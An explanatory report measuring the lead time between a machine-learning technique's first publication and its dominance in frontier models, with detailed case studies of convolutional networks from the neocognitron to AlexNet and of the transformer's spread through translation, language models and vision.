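# How long machine learning techniques take to go from first paper to frontier dominance

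## What a lead time is and how it can be measured

The leading AI systems of 2026 combine many techniques that researchers published separately over several decades. A technique here is any reusable element of how people build or train a system, such as a way of arranging its computations or a procedure for correcting its mistakes. A technique's lead time is the number of years between its publication and its use in most of the strongest models. Researchers have measured similar intervals for cars, television sets and solar cells. Measuring lead times in machine learning is also of practical use to AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

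Much safety research is about a particular kind of system. Some researchers build tools for reading the internal state of one type of network, and others work on checking the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Their work is fully useful only if the AI that ends up mattering is of the kind they studied, so someone starting a five-year project has to guess what the strongest models will look like when it ends. Past lead times can inform that guess. If techniques are usually in print for ten years before the leading developers adopt them, most of what will matter in five years has already been published, and the difficulty is identifying it. If the usual lead time is one year, much of it does not exist yet. In a 2014 post for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord used the word "nearsightedness" for the underlying problem, which is that work done long before a threat arrives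 loses value because people cannot yet tell what form the threat will take.

### The parts of a model

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm called an optimizer repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the network's errors, and the network gradually learns patterns that nobody programmed by hand. A network's architecture is the arrangement of its computations, including how many layers there are, what each one calculates, and which units feed which. Two networks with the same architecture can behave quite differently because they have learned different weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most leading models use the transformer architecture. Its central mechanism,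 attention, determines which parts of the input matter most for interpreting the rest.

The first of the two main stages of training is pre-training, in which developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but has not yet been adapted for any particular use.

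Everything after that is post-training. Developers may fine-tune the base model on a narrower set of examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards can be based on people's preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or on a check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, and call the results reasoning models. One reason to expect different lead times for post-training methods and architectures is that a developer can apply a new post-training method to an existing base model, whereas a new architecture usually requires pre-training again.

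### Three start dates and two end dates

The lead time L of a technique is a subtraction:

L = (date of frontier dominance) − (start date)

Each of the two dates has several reasonable candidates. For the start there are three:

- The *ancestor date* is when somebody published the oldest recognisable form of the technique.
- The *paper date* is when somebody published the version that developers later adopted.
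- The *demonstration date* is when a result first showed specialists that the technique beat its rivals on a task they cared about.

*First frontier use* is the date when a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is first known to have used the technique. *Frontier dominance* is the date by which most leading developers' main models use it. L ends at frontier dominance, but the time to first frontier use is also worth recording, because a researcher may care more about the first powerful system of some kind than about the typical one.

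A hypothetical technique shows how much a lead time depends on the choice of start and end dates. Suppose that in 1995 a doctoral student describes "ledger layers", which let a network write interim results into a small store and read them back later. Computers of the time are too slow to make much use of the idea. In 2012 another group publishes a simpler version that runs well on modern chips. In 2016 that version wins a translation contest by a wide margin. One leading developer builds it into its main model in 2018, and most of the others have done the same by 2020.

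| Start date | To first frontier use (2018) | To frontier dominance (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor (1995) | 23 years | 25 years |
| Paper (2012) | 6 years | 8 years |
| Demonstration (2016) | 2 years | 4 years |

All six numbers are correct, so people can cite the 25 years to argue that the future of AI is visible decades ahead, or the 2 years to argue that it arrives without warning.

The lead times of older technologies also depend on which event is taken as the start. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, give the example of the zipper, which was first patented in 1893 and patented in its "modern" form in 1913, but whose sales took off only in the 1930s. They count from 1913, and counting from 1893 would roughly double the wait. The difference is larger for solar power. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does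 innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, count from the silicon cell that Bell Laboratories made in 1954 and find 37 years to market introduction. Counting from the late 1870s, when physicists established the photovoltaic effect in selenium, gives well over a century.

Gross and colleagues dealt with this by using one kind of start for 13 technologies, generally the first laboratory test of a prototype. For machine learning, the paper date is the best default because publications carry dates, while the other two starts require more judgement about how closely an earlier technique must resemble a later one to count as its ancestor, and about whose tasks count. However, a company may use a technique for some time before publishing it, or never publish it, and then the paper date is too late and the measured lead time is too short.

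### When a technique counts as dominant

Scholars of industrial history have disagreed for decades about when a design counts as dominant. Murmann and Frenken (2006) review the competing definitions in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*. The most exact is from Anderson and Tushman (1990), who call a design dominant if it accounts for over half of new sales or installations for at least four years. Gross and colleagues found thresholds from 1% to 50% of a market in the literature on how technologies spread. They chose 20% of a technology's peak use and conceded that there was no right answer. The median technology took 32 years from invention to reach that threshold, while the LCD television took 20 and the car took 69.

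For frontier AI, a workable rule is that a technique becomes dominant in the first year when more than half of leading developers' main models use it. Each developer counts once, however many models it sells. Deciding which developers are leading also requires a fixed test. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), a database of more than two thousand models, classes a model as frontier if it was in the top ten by training compute when it was released. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is only a stand-in for capability, but outsiders can estimate it even when the developer doesn't disclose it. For years before general-purpose models existed, the count has to cover the leading systems for a particular task, such as recognising images.

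The rule drops Anderson and Tushman's four-year wait, which is too slow for this field. With it, a technique that won its majority in 2024 could not qualify as dominant before 2028. Without the wait, a passing fashion can qualify. The number of leading developers is also small. If there are seven, the date is set when the fourth adopts the technique, so one company's release schedule can move it by a year.

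A more serious weakness is that many of the companies in the count do not say what they have built. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, including its architecture. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Part of that fall may be because the scorers changed the indicators and made several stricter. But Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basics such as parameter counts (the number of weights) and training code for several of their largest systems. Even a company that publishes its weights may explain little about them. Meta, for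 example, released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

When models' weights are public, anyone can inspect their architectures and count how many use a technique. Raschka (2026) catalogues these open-weight models in *Blog and Notes* as they appear. Raschka's tally of their attention mechanisms lists 15 models that mix ordinary attention with "linear" layers, which need less computation because they keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing every token with every other. Another 7 use a related family of recurrent layers, and 6 use sparse attention, which compares each token with only a selection of others.

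Nothing comparable exists for the closed models. In September 2026 the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a looped transformer, a network that runs the same layers several times before it produces the next token. Raschka discussed this as an architecture rumour, and thought the journalist might have meant another technique or misunderstood the method. If the report is right, looping had reached a frontier model by 2026; otherwise the date is still unknown.

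When some developers don't disclose whether they use a technique, its share can be given as a range. If k of n leading developers are known to use it and u don't disclose, the true share lies between k/n and (k + u)/n. The technique is certainly dominant if k/n is above one half, and certainly not if (k + u)/n is one half or less. With ten developers, four known users and five that don't disclose, the share is between 40% and 90%, so we can't tell whether the technique is dominant. Secrecy also affects the recorded date of first frontier use. That date is when outsiders learned of the use, so it can be too late but never too early.

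Mixed designs of the kind in Raschka's tally are a live example. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* traces them to December 2023, when two designs named Mamba and Striped Hyena raised the question of whether a model needs full attention at all. It lists Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4 among the adopters. Unless the closed developers have quietly made the same change, this is a censored case, meaning a technique that has not become dominant by the date of measurement but still might. Its lead time from 2023 is then longer than three years, and nobody can say how much longer. Leaving such cases out would make lead times look shorter than they are, because the slow techniques are the ones still waiting. (Leaving out the techniques that never win is a separate bias, selection on success.)

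Even with full disclosure, researchers would still have to decide what counts as "the same technique". Murmann and Frenken illustrate the problem with Abernathy's history of the car engine. Internal combustion beat steam and electricity to become the dominant design in 1902, while the V-8, a type of internal combustion engine, became dominant in the 1930s. Both dates are correct, but they are about three decades apart because internal combustion is a broader category than the V-8.

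Whether a current model counts as a transformer can depend on the definition. Raschka records that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro has 69 layers that use a linear type of attention and 24 that use sparse attention. It is a transformer if the term covers any stack of layers that use some form of attention to move information between tokens, but not if the term requires full attention in every layer, as in the original design.

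Anyone measuring a lead time should define the technique before choosing the dates, and use the same definition for both. Using a broad definition for the first paper and a narrow one for frontier dominance will lengthen any lead time, since almost every idea has some distant precursor and its latest variant is always recent. How broad the definition should be depends on what the safety research assumes. A tool that reads attention patterns may fail on a model whose layers are mostly linear, so its makers need the narrow definition. People who monitor written chains of thought can ignore the type of layer, as long as the model still reasons in text.

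### Existing, identifiable, predicted

A long lead time does not show that the field could have predicted a technique's success. The technique may have been in print before anyone could tell that it would become dominant. Even if people could have predicted its success, they may not have done so.

Ledger layers were in print from 1995, but a diligent reader of that year's theses would have found them among hundreds of other proposals, many with an equally good case. Picking a winner takes evidence that separates it from its rivals, and in the story the first such evidence is the contest of 2016. Even that evidence is weak, since a win at translation might not carry over to other tasks. A safety researcher who wanted to prepare for ledger layers therefore had at most about four years before they became dominant, 25 years after the idea first appeared. For this purpose, the lead time from the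 demonstration date is the closest to a usable warning, and the lead time from the paper date is only an upper limit on it.

Whether anyone predicted a technique's success is a matter of historical record. Suppose an engineer wrote in 2009 that ledger layers would one day be everywhere. That forecast would be correct, but it would be weak evidence that the outcome was foreseeable, because when enough people champion enough techniques, someone will have championed the winner. It would be stronger evidence if the engineer had given reasons that others could have checked at the time, or had correctly predicted the winners of several earlier contests. If no forecast exists, it may be because nobody could have made one or because nobody asked.

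We can use dated documents to find when a technique first appeared and when someone predicted it would dominate, but we have to infer when it became identifiable as the future dominant technique. That inference relies on the evidence available at the time and on how whole groups of forecasters fared, including those who backed losing designs. Anderson and Tushman held that a dominant design can be known only in retrospect, though Murmann and Frenken note that Utterback and Suarez disagreed. If Anderson and Tushman are also right about AI, nobody can identify the dominant technique before it dominates, and even a lead time of 25 years wouldn't help a safety researcher choose which technique to work on.

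## AlexNet and the age of the algorithms behind earlier breakthroughs

The rise of convolutional networks is unusually easy to date because their decisive success came in a public contest whose organisers published every team's results. These are neural networks designed for images. A convolutional layer applies the same small detector, with the same weights, at every position in the picture, so a network that learns to find an edge in one corner can find it in any other. Reusing the weights also means the network has far fewer of them to learn. Most vision researchers ignored convolutional networks for more than twenty years, then adopted them within about two years.

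### The dates

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes AlexNet's ancestor, a network that Kunihiko Fukushima built at the laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK. He took the design from a model of the visual system. Layers of "S-cells", which each responded to one feature at one place, alternated with layers of "C-cells", which each responded if any of several neighbouring S-cells did. This made the output almost independent of where a pattern sat in the picture. All the S-cells in a group had the same weights, which is the central idea of convolution. The network learned without labels, by strengthening the connections of whichever cells already responded most. Fukushima had published preliminary reports in 1979, so one could argue for that date instead.

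The version that developers later adopted learns by backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how much each weight contributed to the network's error so that training can correct all the weights together. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained such a network to read zip codes from US mail. It had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters, because many connections shared weights. It got 3.4% of the test digits wrong, which the team thought was about as good as any system at the time. They compared their design to the neocognitron and named the training method as the notable difference, so this report uses 1989 as the paper date.

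The demonstration came 23 years later, in the ImageNet contest. From 2010 its organisers asked teams each year to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network now called AlexNet. In ImageNet's official results, its error rate was 16.4% with only the supplied training images and 15.3% with extra ones. The runner-up, a team from Tokyo, had 26.2%. The 16.4%, which comes from averaging five networks, is the fairer figure to compare. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), reports that one network alone had 18.2%, which would still have won by eight points. Less than one point separated second, third and fourth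 place.

Two earlier results could also count as the demonstration. The Bell Laboratories network did well on digits in 1989, and in 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained convolutional networks on graphics processors with excellent results on small images. But many vision researchers regarded small collections of digits as toys, and choosing 2011 would add only a year.

*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* records no deep learning entries in the contest in 2010 or 2011 and one, AlexNet, in 2012. ("Deep" here means having many layers.) The organisers' own paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), reports that the "vast majority" of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, as did almost all teams in 2014. By the majority rule, the technique became dominant in 2013.

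| Start date | To first frontier use (2012) | To frontier dominance (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor: neocognitron (1980) | 32 years | 33 years |
| Paper: LeCun's digit reader (1989) | 23 years | 24 years |
| Demonstration: AlexNet (2012) | 0 years | 1 year |

The figure is zero because AlexNet was both the evidence that convolutional networks would win and the first leading system to use one, so people who waited for that evidence had no advance notice.

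The one-year figure is less reliable than it looks, because contest teams are only a rough substitute for leading developers. Six teams entered in 2012 and 24 in 2013, most of them new. One consisted of a high-school student and a self-employed partner, and had an error rate of 82%. The majority therefore came largely from newcomers, and established groups may have switched more slowly. The speed of the switch also depended on the task. The 2013 winner in object detection (finding every object in a scene) still relied on hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to rescore the results. In an epilogue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues said the field switched in "the next year or two". One to two years is probably the safest estimate.

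### What filled the gap

The 1989 and 2012 networks are similar and differ mainly in size. LeCun's team trained the 1989 network on 9,840 images of 16 by 16 pixels, which took three days on a Sun workstation. Krizhevsky's team trained AlexNet, the 2012 network, on 1.2 million colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which took five or six days on two graphics cards. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, about 23,000 times as many as the 1989 network, and was trained on about 120 times as many images in roughly twice the time.

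Labelled photo collections as large as ImageNet were new. PASCAL VOC, the contest that ImageNet's organisers took as their model, offered 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010, while that year's ImageNet contest had 1,461,406 in 1,000 categories. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that a small group of annotators could not have labelled that many images. The organisers took photographs from Flickr and search engines, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label them. Flickr opened in 2004 and Mechanical Turk in 2005, so nobody could have built ImageNet this way in the 1990s.

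The AlexNet team trained its network on graphics processors (GPUs) developed for video games. These processors perform many simple multiplications at once, and a neural network's computation consists mostly of such multiplications. AlexNet was too big for the three gigabytes of memory on one card, so the team split it across two. They wrote that they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

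They also needed several fixes to make a network of this size learn:

- *Rectified linear units.* The usual way to calculate a unit's output was tanh(x), a curve that flattens out at both ends. Where the curve is flat, a change in the input barely changes the output, so training has little to work with. AlexNet used f(x) = max(0, x), which doesn't flatten for positive inputs. In a test on a smaller network, this reached the same training error six times faster.
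- *Dropout.* For each training example the computer switched off each unit in two of the layers with probability one half. Units could then not rely on particular other units, which reduced overfitting, the tendency to memorise the training examples instead of learning something general.
- *Extra images by cropping and mirroring.* The team trained on shifted and reflected pieces of each photograph. This multiplied the training set by 2,048, although the copies were of course very similar to each other.

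The AlexNet paper credits dropout to work from 2012 and rectified units to work from 2010, but the function that rectified units compute, max(0, x), is older. Fukushima's 1980 equations for the neocognitron, AlexNet's ancestor, already applied it to the output of each S-cell. It had been in print for 32 years by the time of AlexNet, without anyone having a reason to single it out.

It is hard to say which ingredient mattered most, because they all arrived in one contest entry. In the epilogue, Krizhevsky and colleagues call the ImageNet dataset "the essential missing ingredient", but in the prologue to the same reprint they say that deep networks had needed both far more labelled data and "hugely more computation". In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), the sociologists Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning took over because it benefited more than other methods from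 data and computing, and that no major intellectual advance was involved. The resemblance between the two networks supports their argument, though the fixes count somewhat against it, since Krizhevsky's team say they could not have experimented with networks that large using the older type of unit. The wait for data and processors seems to account for most of the 23 years, and the fixes seem to have come soon after researchers could run the experiments that showed which ones worked.

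### Why specialists doubted it

According to the same prologue, in the year AlexNet won, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers believed that people had to design such a system by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton, who later wrote that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 contest.

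The doubters were partly prejudiced, but they also had evidence. Backpropagation had raised hopes in the 1980s and then disappointed researchers, who could not get networks with many layers to learn. Meanwhile, hand-designed methods kept improving. The ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011 had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. Both used hand-designed features, and the 2011 winner summarised them with Fisher vectors, which Perronnin and Dance had introduced to vision in a 2007 paper. Fisher vectors took four years to go from that paper to winning the contest, and they lost the lead a year later.

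The essayist gwern argues in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* that the mistake was nearly unavoidable. When computers are weak and data is scarce, researchers get better results by building their own knowledge into a system than by letting it learn. The methods that would gain most from scale therefore look worst, attract little money and produce few results, which seems to confirm that they are useless. This changes only when computing becomes so cheap that a few enthusiasts can afford the many failed experiments needed to get a working system. On this view, inventing convolution or backpropagation decades earlier would have changed little.

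The argument that the technique had to wait for hardware and data can't be tested, and it would excuse almost any neglected idea. It is more convincing for the 1990s than for the years just before AlexNet. Nvidia opened its graphics processors to general programming in 2007, and ImageNet appeared in 2009. If those were the missing pieces, more open-minded specialists might have shortened the 23 years between paper and demonstration by perhaps three.

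Koch and Peterson's history helps explain why doubt about neural networks ended so quickly. From the late 1980s, under pressure from government funders, AI researchers increasingly judged their work by benchmarks, which are shared tests with a single score. A group that thought neural networks were bad science could still see that one had beaten its own system by ten points on the same photographs. In fields without such a test, a technique could take much longer to go from demonstration to dominance.

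### Wissner-Gross's six breakthroughs

One success cannot show whether a gap of decades is normal. *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay for Edge by the scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross, gives the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset at the time of six well-publicised advances in AI.

| Advance | Algorithm | Age | Dataset | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech (1994) | Hidden Markov model | 10 years | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 years |
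| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess (1997) | NegaScout search | 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation (2005) | Statistical machine translation | 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens from Google Web and News | 0 years |
| IBM's Watson wins at *Jeopardy!* (2011) | Mixture of experts | 20 years | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and other sources | 1 year |
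| Google's GoogLeNet nears human performance at classifying objects (2014) | Convolutional network | 25 years | ImageNet | 4 years |
| DeepMind matches people at 29 Atari games (2015) | Q-learning | 23 years | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 years |

The algorithm ages total 109 years, with a mean of 18.2, a range of 10 to 25 and a standard deviation of 5.6. The dataset ages total 16 years, with a mean of 2.7, a range of 0 to 6 and a standard deviation of 2.2. Wissner-Gross rounded these means to "about eighteen" and "less than three" and called the datasets about six times faster. The unrounded ratio is 6.8. He concluded that the algorithms behind breakthroughs often lie unused in the literature until somebody assembles the right data. He suggested that building datasets could speed up progress tenfold, and that work on making AI friendly might do better to focus on data than on algorithms.

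The arithmetic is correct, but the tally is not strong enough evidence to conclude that most of the algorithms that matter in 2035 have already been published.

Wissner-Gross started from famous successes, so the tally is biased toward techniques that succeeded, and it leaves out those that rose and fell quickly, like the Fisher vector. A margin of error for the mean would run from about 12 to 24 years, but calculating it assumes a random sample of breakthroughs, which this was not. Wissner-Gross also measured the time to a famous result, not to the point when most leading systems used the algorithm, so the 18-year mean is not a lead time to dominance.

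The start dates make the algorithms look old. In five of the six cases, the essay says the system used a "variant" of the algorithm but dates the original. Most of the tally therefore uses a broad definition of the algorithm for the start date and a narrow one for the end date. GoogLeNet's design was new in 2014, and DeepMind's variant of Q-learning, which combined it with a deep convolutional network, dates from 2013. Counting from those versions gives ages of 0 and 2 years instead of 25 and 23, and lowers the mean to 10.5. Dating convolutional networks from the neocognitron would instead make GoogLeNet's algorithm 34 years old.

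Some of the dataset dates have the opposite problem. For Google's translator and for Watson, the essay counts from when the collection was gathered or last updated, so a collection that is updated regularly always counts as new. Wikipedia, Watson's main source, opened in 2001, so its age could just as well be 10 years as 1. Using 10 years makes the mean dataset age 4.2 years. Datasets are still younger than algorithms, but with the revised figure of 10.5 years for algorithms, the ratio of algorithm age to dataset age falls from 6.8 to 2.5.

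The datasets would tend to be young even if a lack of data had never delayed a breakthrough, because ImageNet and the Arcade Learning Environment were tests as well as training material. GoogLeNet could not have come close to human performance on ImageNet before ImageNet existed. When researchers report breakthroughs as benchmark scores, the benchmark is usually only a few years old, because they move on from benchmarks they have nearly solved.

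The most serious omission is hardware, which has no column. The graphics card that Krizhevsky's team used went on sale in late 2010, the same year as the first ImageNet contest. If the newest ingredient was the bottleneck, it could have been the card as easily as the photographs. Deep Blue also ran on new hardware, chess chips that IBM had designed for it. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) compared the effects of algorithms and hardware in a different set of six fields, and found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* uses about a hundred vision models to separate the effects of algorithms, computing power and data on ImageNet progress. It estimates that algorithms improved enough every nine months to match the effect of doubling computing power. That is hard to reconcile with an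 account in which the algorithm dates from 1989 and only the data changes.

### The essay's own forecast

Wissner-Gross also predicted in the essay that "we might already possess the algorithms and hardware" for machines to write long creative works at a human level, complete standardised exams or even pass the Turing test within "a few years", given suitable datasets. This forecast can hardly be wrong, because it includes "might" and gives no probability, but enough time has passed to assess how well each part of the reasoning held up.

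The forecast was right that the abilities were coming, at a time when many people would have dismissed it, but its timing was a little early. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in 2023, seven years later, which is longer than "a few" years usually means.

Wissner-Gross's claim that the algorithms already existed is true only if "algorithms" is defined broadly, to mean the main ideas, which were already in print. Backpropagation was decades old, and researchers had added attention to translation networks in 2014. But the transformer, which GPT-4 used, did not appear until June 2017, about a year and a half after the essay.

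The part about data did worst, although it was the point of the essay. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, learned mostly from Common Crawl, an archive of ordinary web pages that began in 2008. Nobody had to assemble a special collection of essays, exams and conversations first. The bulk of the text came from a source that was twelve years old, while the architecture was three years old, which reverses the pattern in the tally. (Counting from the latest pages in the archive would make the data young again, as with Watson.)

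A safety researcher who believed the essay in 2016 and set out to study the best existing language systems would have worked mainly on recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a summary forward. Work on how these networks store the summary would have been of little use for transformers, which look back at the earlier words directly. Work on attention would have stayed useful longer, but in 2016 attention was still an addition to other designs. The 2017 paper later showed that a network could use attention without the recurrent part.

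## The transformer: from the 2017 paper to most language models

The transformer took about two years to go from its first paper to most of the leading language models. Convolutional networks took 24 years to make the equivalent step in vision. The two-year figure excludes the almost three years that attention had existed before the transformer paper, and the years developers later spent making the same design bigger.

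### Attention with and without a recurrent network

Attention entered machine translation in September 2014 to fix a problem with long sentences. Translation networks then used a recurrent encoder to compress the source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, and a recurrent decoder to write the translation from that list. A single list did not represent long sentences well. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept a separate list for every source word.

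Before it writes output word i, their network calculates a score eᵢⱼ for each source word j, which measures how much that word matters at this point. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

It then mixes the source words' lists in those proportions, cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ, where hⱼ is the list for word j. For example, the French translation of "European Economic Area" starts with "zone". If the scores for the three English words were 0, 1 and 2, the weights would be 9%, 24% and 67%, and the mixture would come mostly from the list for "Area". The network learns to produce useful scores during training. On English-to-French news, attention raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a human translation, from 0 to 100) from 17.8 to 26.8.

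Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent parts. Their transformer compares the tokens of a text directly with one another. From each token it calculates a query, a key and a value, which are again lists of numbers. The match between one token's query and another's key sets a weight, and the first token's new representation is the weighted sum of the values:

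Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, softmax is the same conversion of scores into weights, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming so large that training stalls. The comparison doesn't depend on word order, so the network also needs a code for each token's position. During training, a transformer layer can process all the words of a 50-word sentence at once, which suits graphics processors, while a recurrent network needs 50 successive steps.

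### The dates

The ancestor date is September 2014. One could also argue for 2016, when Parikh and colleagues used attention without a recurrent network to compare pairs of sentences. That would shorten the intervals by nearly two years. The paper date is June 2017. For translation specialists, the same paper was also the demonstration, because the transformer scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, compared with 26.4 for the best earlier system, which combined several networks. The transformer took less than a third as much computation to train as that system.

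Translation also provides the best count of who switched, because the field held an annual contest. According to Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018), in *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*, 29 systems in that year's contest used the transformer, four used the older recurrent design with attention, three used a statistical method and two used hand-written rules. The transformer's share of these 38 systems was 76%, sixteen months after the 2017 paper. The organisers also scored five anonymous online services whose designs they didn't know. Even if none of the five used the transformer, its share would have been 29 of 43, or 67%. Some entries mixed transformers with other designs, so the count is a little less certain than these figures suggest. But unlike the ImageNet majority of 2013, this majority did not depend on newcomers, since Alibaba, Facebook, Microsoft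 and Tencent had all switched.

Outside translation, the first frontier use was OpenAI's GPT in June 2018. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it for each of 12 language tasks. The model set records on nine of them. Google's BERT followed in October 2018 with records on eleven tasks. The May 2019 version of the paper, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), omits a full description of the transformer because its use "has become common". In October 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) called the transformer the "de-facto standard" for language.

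Transformers therefore became the majority of leading language models some time between late 2018 and 2020. The best single estimate is 2019, when OpenAI's GPT-2, Google's T5 and Facebook's RoBERTa, all transformers, came out.

| Start date | To most translation entries (October 2018) | To most leading language models (2019) | To GPT-3 (May 2020) | To ChatGPT (November 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
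| Ancestor: attention in translation (September 2014) | 4 years 1 month | about 5 years | 5 years 8 months | 8 years 2 months |
| Paper, and demonstration in translation (June 2017) | 1 year 4 months | about 2 years | 2 years 11 months | 5 years 5 months |
| Demonstration on other language tasks: GPT (June 2018) | 4 months | about 1 year | 1 year 11 months | 4 years 5 months |

Only the first two columns of intervals measure adoption. The transformer was already dominant by the time of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and researchers spent the extra years scaling it up and, for ChatGPT, working on further training methods.

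### Adopting the design and scaling it up

Researchers adopted the transformer quickly, partly because switching to it took little computing or effort. The smaller of the two 2017 models trained in 12 hours on eight graphics processors. The team published its code, and by the 2018 contest several free translation toolkits included the design. A university group could replace its network and keep its data and the rest of its methods.

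Scaling took longer and cost far more, as each model's training compute shows.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer for translation | June 2017 | 213 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT | June 2018 | about 110 million | 8.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| BERT-Large | October 2018 | 340 million | 5.3 × 10²⁰ |
| T5-11B | October 2019 | 11 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |

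In just under three years, training compute grew about 14,000-fold. Adoption and scaling overlapped, so their durations can't be added. By late 2019, when most language models used the transformer, T5 already used about 1,400 times as much training compute as the 2017 model.

The architecture changed little over this period. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe their approach to GPT-3 as similar to GPT-2's, with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. To isolate the effect of size, they trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. Average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rose with size, and rose fastest when the prompt included a few worked examples. A tool for reading attention patterns would therefore have worked on both a 2018 transformer and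 a 2020 one, even though the two could differ greatly in ability.

When OpenAI announced GPT two years earlier, it noted that it had trained the model for a month on a single machine with eight graphics processors, using only about 5 gigabytes of text. It said this left "significant room for improvement" from more compute and data. Training GPT-3 on the same machine would have taken more than 300 years.

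Specialists adopted convolutional networks after most of the wait for data and processors was over, but they adopted the transformer before much of the growth in data and computing. Someone who bet on the winning architecture in the translation contest in October 2018 had four years to study it before ChatGPT appeared. They would still have had to assume that an architecture that worked for translation would work for language in general, though GPT and BERT had by then made that a much safer assumption.

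### The slower move into vision

The transformer paper has a different lead time for images. Vaswani's team planned from the start to try images, audio and video, but in October 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues still described convolutional networks as dominant in vision. Their paper gave the first strong evidence that a plain transformer could beat convolutional networks. It came 3 years and 4 months after the transformer paper and 6 years and 1 month after attention appeared in translation.

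One obstacle was that comparing each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image with every other takes about 2.5 billion comparisons per layer. Dosovitskiy's team cut the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treated each square as a token, which reduced this to 196 tokens and about 38,000 comparisons per layer. Their largest model classified 88.55% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A leading convolutional network trained on the same image collection reached 87.54% and needed about four times as much computation to train.

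The transformer beat convolutional networks only after training on a very large collection of images. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, it did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size, and its full advantage appeared with Google's private set of 303 million. But a lack of data can't explain the whole wait, because Google researchers had described that set in 2017, the year of the transformer paper. Hardware wasn't obviously the limit either, since a smaller version that did well on most tests took about 30 days to train on a standard eight-core cloud machine. Part of the delay seems to have been the time it took somebody to try the simple version at scale. Other groups had worked on more complicated attention patterns, which ran inefficiently on existing chips.

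There is no count for vision like the one for translation. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes vision transformers as "challenging the dominance" of convolutional networks, which falls short of replacing them. The time from paper to dominance in vision is therefore at least 3 years and 4 months, with no firm upper limit.

### Looking for the shift in abstracts

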